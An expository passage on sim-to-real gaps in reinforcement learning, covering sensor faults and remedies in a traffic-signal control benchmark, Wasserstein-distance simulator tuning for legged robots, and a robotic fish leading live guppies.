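The readings changed far more in Ingolstadt, where drivers lost 2 seconds, than in Hangzhou, where they lost nearly ten minutes. The comparison is imperfect because the queue is only part of the observation and the two networks differ in size.

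Adding sensor faults sometimes improved performance. Each combined setting uses one of the four detection zones and adds noise and failures. In 21 of the 40 cases, DQN lost less time in the combined setting than with the short detection zone alone. At Bullhead 1, adding noise and a few failures to the 100-metre zone cut the time lost from 2,216 to 280 seconds. A likely explanation is that DQN always makes the same choice for the same reading, so it can get stuck serving one stream of traffic while the others wait, until random errors change the reading and make it switch.

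The effect of a fault also depends on the policy. At Bullhead 1, the weakest noise added 251 seconds with DQN and 7 with PressLight. On the three-signal Bullhead 3 network, the same noise added 120 seconds with DQN and 2,080 with PressLight. A measure of the noise alone could not predict both results.

Action delays do more harm than any other fault in the benchmark, but they don't affect the sensors. If engineers replayed the same recorded traffic through the detectors of both environments, the distance between the two sets of observations would be zero. Once the delayed signals control traffic, queues grow and the observations change. The distance would then be large, but engineers looking for the cause might start by checking the detectors, even though they work correctly.

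A change of goals has no effect even on the observations in closed loop, because an unaltered policy goes on acting as before. Al Rafi and colleagues measure the loss in this case as regret:

$$\text{regret}_\pi = R_{\text{oracle}} - R_\pi$$

Here R is the score on the agency's true objective, and the oracle is a policy trained directly on that objective. The unaltered policy had positive regret on every network and in every setting. In the safety setting, for example, the agency's objective gives most weight to near-collisions, which CityFlow doesn't compute. The I-24 reward has a similar limitation because it scores speeds and signs but not crashes.

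Even a true objective can be badly written. The team's first version of the fairness objective penalised unequal service between the approaches to a junction. A policy that caused gridlock scored well because it served every approach equally badly, so the researchers had to add a penalty for waiting.

### Which remedies recovered the loss

Domain randomization trains a policy under many randomly chosen conditions, in the hope that it will cope with whatever it meets later. For sensor faults, the team drew a new detection zone, noise level and failure probability for each training episode. Reconstruction instead uses a second neural network to estimate the correct readings from the corrupted ones and gives the policy the estimates. The medians for DQN are:

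| Sensor fault | No remedy | Domain randomization | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed detectors | 69 s | 265 s | 138 s |
| Noisy readings | 102 s | 60 s | 30 s |
| All three faults together | 252 s | 65 s | 74 s |
| Short detection zones | 322 s | 103 s | 54 s |

Both remedies helped with every fault except failed detectors, where they made the median loss two to four times as large. A failed detector's zero looks like an empty lane, so the reconstruction network has little information to work with. Domain randomization prepares the policy for every kind of poor sensing at once, which may make it do worse when most sensors are fine. At Ingolstadt 1 with the 100-metre zone, the original policy lost 6 seconds and the randomized one lost 124.

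The size of a loss therefore indicated little about how much of it a remedy could recover. Delays caused the largest loss, yet two methods removed most of it. Delayed-Q predicts how traffic will develop before earlier decisions take effect, and chooses its action for the predicted traffic. PRLight makes a similar prediction in a single step. Both assumed a delay of 20 seconds and still worked well with delays of up to 60 seconds. Oblivious-Q trained under the delay but acted on the current observation, and it recovered little, so training under the delay was evidently not enough without a prediction.

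Most of the loss from blocked signal changes could also be recovered. The best results came from combining retraining with a shield, which replaces a forbidden action with the policy's highest-ranked permitted one. The action mask on I-24 works similarly.

For changes in vehicle behaviour, the benchmark includes grounded action transformation, which learns to alter the policy's actions inside the training simulator so that traffic there responds as it does in the "real" environment. The basic version recovered almost nothing. Two later versions did about as well as domain randomization, and so did a method that estimates the real vehicles' acceleration, braking and spacing.

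Al Rafi and colleagues conclude that methods that estimate what has changed tend to recover more than methods that make the policy insensitive to change. The evidence from delays and noisy readings supports this, but domain randomization was slightly better than reconstruction when DQN faced all three sensor faults, and shielded domain randomization was the best remedy for blocked changes. For changed goals, only the method that estimates the agency's hidden priorities improved on the original policy. It keeps that policy as a fallback, so by design it can't do worse.

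Some of these remedies would be slow to apply on a real road. The rules allow each method up to 100 one-hour episodes in the "real" environment. Running all 100 would take 20 weeks at one morning peak per working day, and a partly trained policy might control the signals during that time.

### Tuning the simulator of a walking robot

Dao and Fern used a Wasserstein distance to reduce a gap. They worked with the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and the average of one-dimensional distances described earlier. Their procedure has four steps:

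1. Train a walking policy in the standard simulator.
2. Run it on the robot 64 times for four seconds each, with random speed commands, and record the joint positions, joint velocities and actions.
3. Run the same policy in the simulator and search for changes to the simulator that make the distance between the two sets of data as small as possible.
4. Continue training the policy in the adjusted simulator and put it back on the robot.

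The 64 runs provide only 256 seconds of data. The search tries many versions of the simulator and concentrates on the more successful ones, so it needs no formula for how each change affects the distance.

The researchers first tested the method between two simulators, where they knew the correct answer. They gave the target simulator certain values for joint friction and armature (extra inertia at a joint) and checked whether the search could find these six values. Without noise, methods that compare the two robots moment by moment were almost exact. The Wasserstein method was close for most values but put the friction of the lowest leg joint at 0.116 instead of 0.100. The ranking changed when Dao and Fern added random forces at the joints and shifted the recordings by up to a tenth of a second:

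| Noise in joint torque | Wasserstein distance | Moment by moment, same joint data | Moment by moment, with body position and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 N·m | 8.0% | 15.2% | 7.3% |
| 2.5 N·m | 8.3% | 40.7% | 15.6% |
| 5.0 N·m | 18.7% | 86.3% | 37.8% |

The percentages are average errors in the six values. If two robots walk with the same gait but half a step apart, their joint positions differ at almost every moment, although over a few seconds their joints pass through the same positions equally often. The Wasserstein distance is not affected by this difference in timing, which here comes only from when each recording happened to start.

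Improving the policy required both a suitable distance and adjusting the right part of the simulator. When the true difference was in friction and armature, adjusting those six values gave a policy about as good as one trained on the target. Adjusting a small neural network that adds forces at the joints gave no improvement over the original policy. When the true difference was a spring attached to one leg, adjusting the neural network worked well, while adjusting friction and armature produced a policy far worse than the original.

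The researchers tied a spring to a rear leg of the physical robot. With the original policy, the robot ended up about 2 metres off course when told to walk forwards or backwards at 1 m/s, and it failed when told to walk sideways in one direction. After the simulator was tuned, the robot completed every test with the new policy. In the forward test, the error along the direction of travel fell from 2.0 to about 0.2 metres.

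In a harder test, the robot walked on its hind legs, with no spring. Across six commands, its average distance from the intended end point fell from 0.49 to 0.14 metres. Five of the six results improved, but when the robot turned in one direction, the error rose from about 0.03 to 0.29 metres. Dao and Fern measured the positions by hand to within about 0.05 metres and reported one value per command, so the overall improvement is more certain than any single result.

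In these hardware tests, tuning the simulator to reduce the distance improved transfer. The paper doesn't give the distances before and after tuning, so readers can't tell whether a larger reduction improves transfer more.

The method failed on Digit, a humanoid robot that fell over whenever it tried to walk backwards. The recordings contained no successful backward steps, and the search couldn't find a simulator that reproduced the fall. Dao and Fern warn that the gap may persist in such cases even when the measured distance is small. The search could also match recordings of falls by making the simulated robot fall for an unrelated reason.

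A road agency could use much of this procedure, because it needs only the observations and actions that a controller already logs. A team could adjust the share of drivers who obey the signs, along with their following distances, until the simulated readings matched the real ones. The robot and its simulator received the same speed commands to make the comparison fair. On I-24, the equivalent would be to give the simulator each morning's actual traffic demand. Otherwise the search might compensate for a busy day by making the simulated drivers more hesitant.

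Two of the method's advantages are weaker on a road. Traffic engineers often need to get the timing right, since a queue that forms an hour late is a real error. One-dimensional distances can also miss the mismatch that stop-and-go waves create. If the recordings contain no closed carriageway, the tuned simulator may be as wrong about closures as Digit's simulator was about walking backwards.

### A robotic fish among live guppies

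*Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior* (Hocke, Gerken and colleagues, 2026) measured distance and performance in the same trials. The robot is a plastic guppy that a magnet moves around a tank one metre square. It has to lead a live guppy back and forth between two places, and its score is the number of times the live fish reaches the current goal in 15 minutes.

The researchers trained one policy with each of four models of how a guppy behaves. In the simplest model, the fish always swims straight towards the robot. The zone model makes it turn away, align or approach depending on the distance, and the force model treats these tendencies as forces on its movement. The fourth model is a neural network trained on recordings of real guppies. Each policy then completed 18 simulated trials and 18 trials with live fish:

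| Model used in training | Goals per simulated trial | Goals per real trial | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 60.4 | 9.8 | 51.3 |
| Zones | 40.7 | 5.8 | 34.9 |
| Forces | 50.9 | 21.0 | 29.9 |
| Neural network | 11.8 | 12.9 | 7.8 |

These distances compare scores rather than observations, so they measure the performance gap directly. For the zone and force models, the distance equals the difference between the two averages, to the precision given. For the neural network, the averages differ by 1.1 goals, and most of the distance of 7.8 comes from the greater variation among live fish. On I-24, the simulated runs also varied less than the real days.

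Hocke and colleagues checked each distance with a permutation test that shuffled whole trials 100,000 times, and all four p-values were below 0.01. In simulation, they also trained five more policies per model with different random seeds. The variance between models was 134 times the variance between policies trained on the same model, so the choice of seed is unlikely to explain the differences.

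The policy with the smallest distance wasn't the most successful. The policy trained with the force model reached 378 goals with live fish over its 18 trials, against 232 for the one trained with the neural network. The force model's simulated fish followed much too readily, but the tactics the policy learned from them also worked on real guppies. The policy trained with the simplest model also reached more goals than the one trained with the zone model, even though its distance was larger.

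The study also compared nine aspects of behaviour, such as the fish's speed and its distance from the robot and the walls, which are closer to a controller's observations than the scores are. For each aspect, the researchers ranked the four models by the distance between simulated and real behaviour. The average ranks put the models in the same order as the performance gap did, with the neural network first and the simplest model last. Two unrelated rankings of four models would match by chance one time in 24, so this is modest evidence that a simulator with more realistic behaviour also predicts performance better.

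A good match on a single aspect of behaviour could be misleading. The simplest model described guppies poorly, but it did well on how quickly the gap between fish and robot changed. It did so only because its policy happened to send the robot to the goal and leave it waiting there.

On a road, models of drivers would take the place of the fish models. A team could train one policy with each driver model, let each policy control the signs on a number of mornings, and compare simulated and real travel times or warning rates. Testing four policies for 18 mornings each would take 72 working days, or more than 14 weeks. The team would have to assign policies to mornings at random, because otherwise the effects of a change in the weather or lengthy roadworks could be mistaken for a difference between the driver models.
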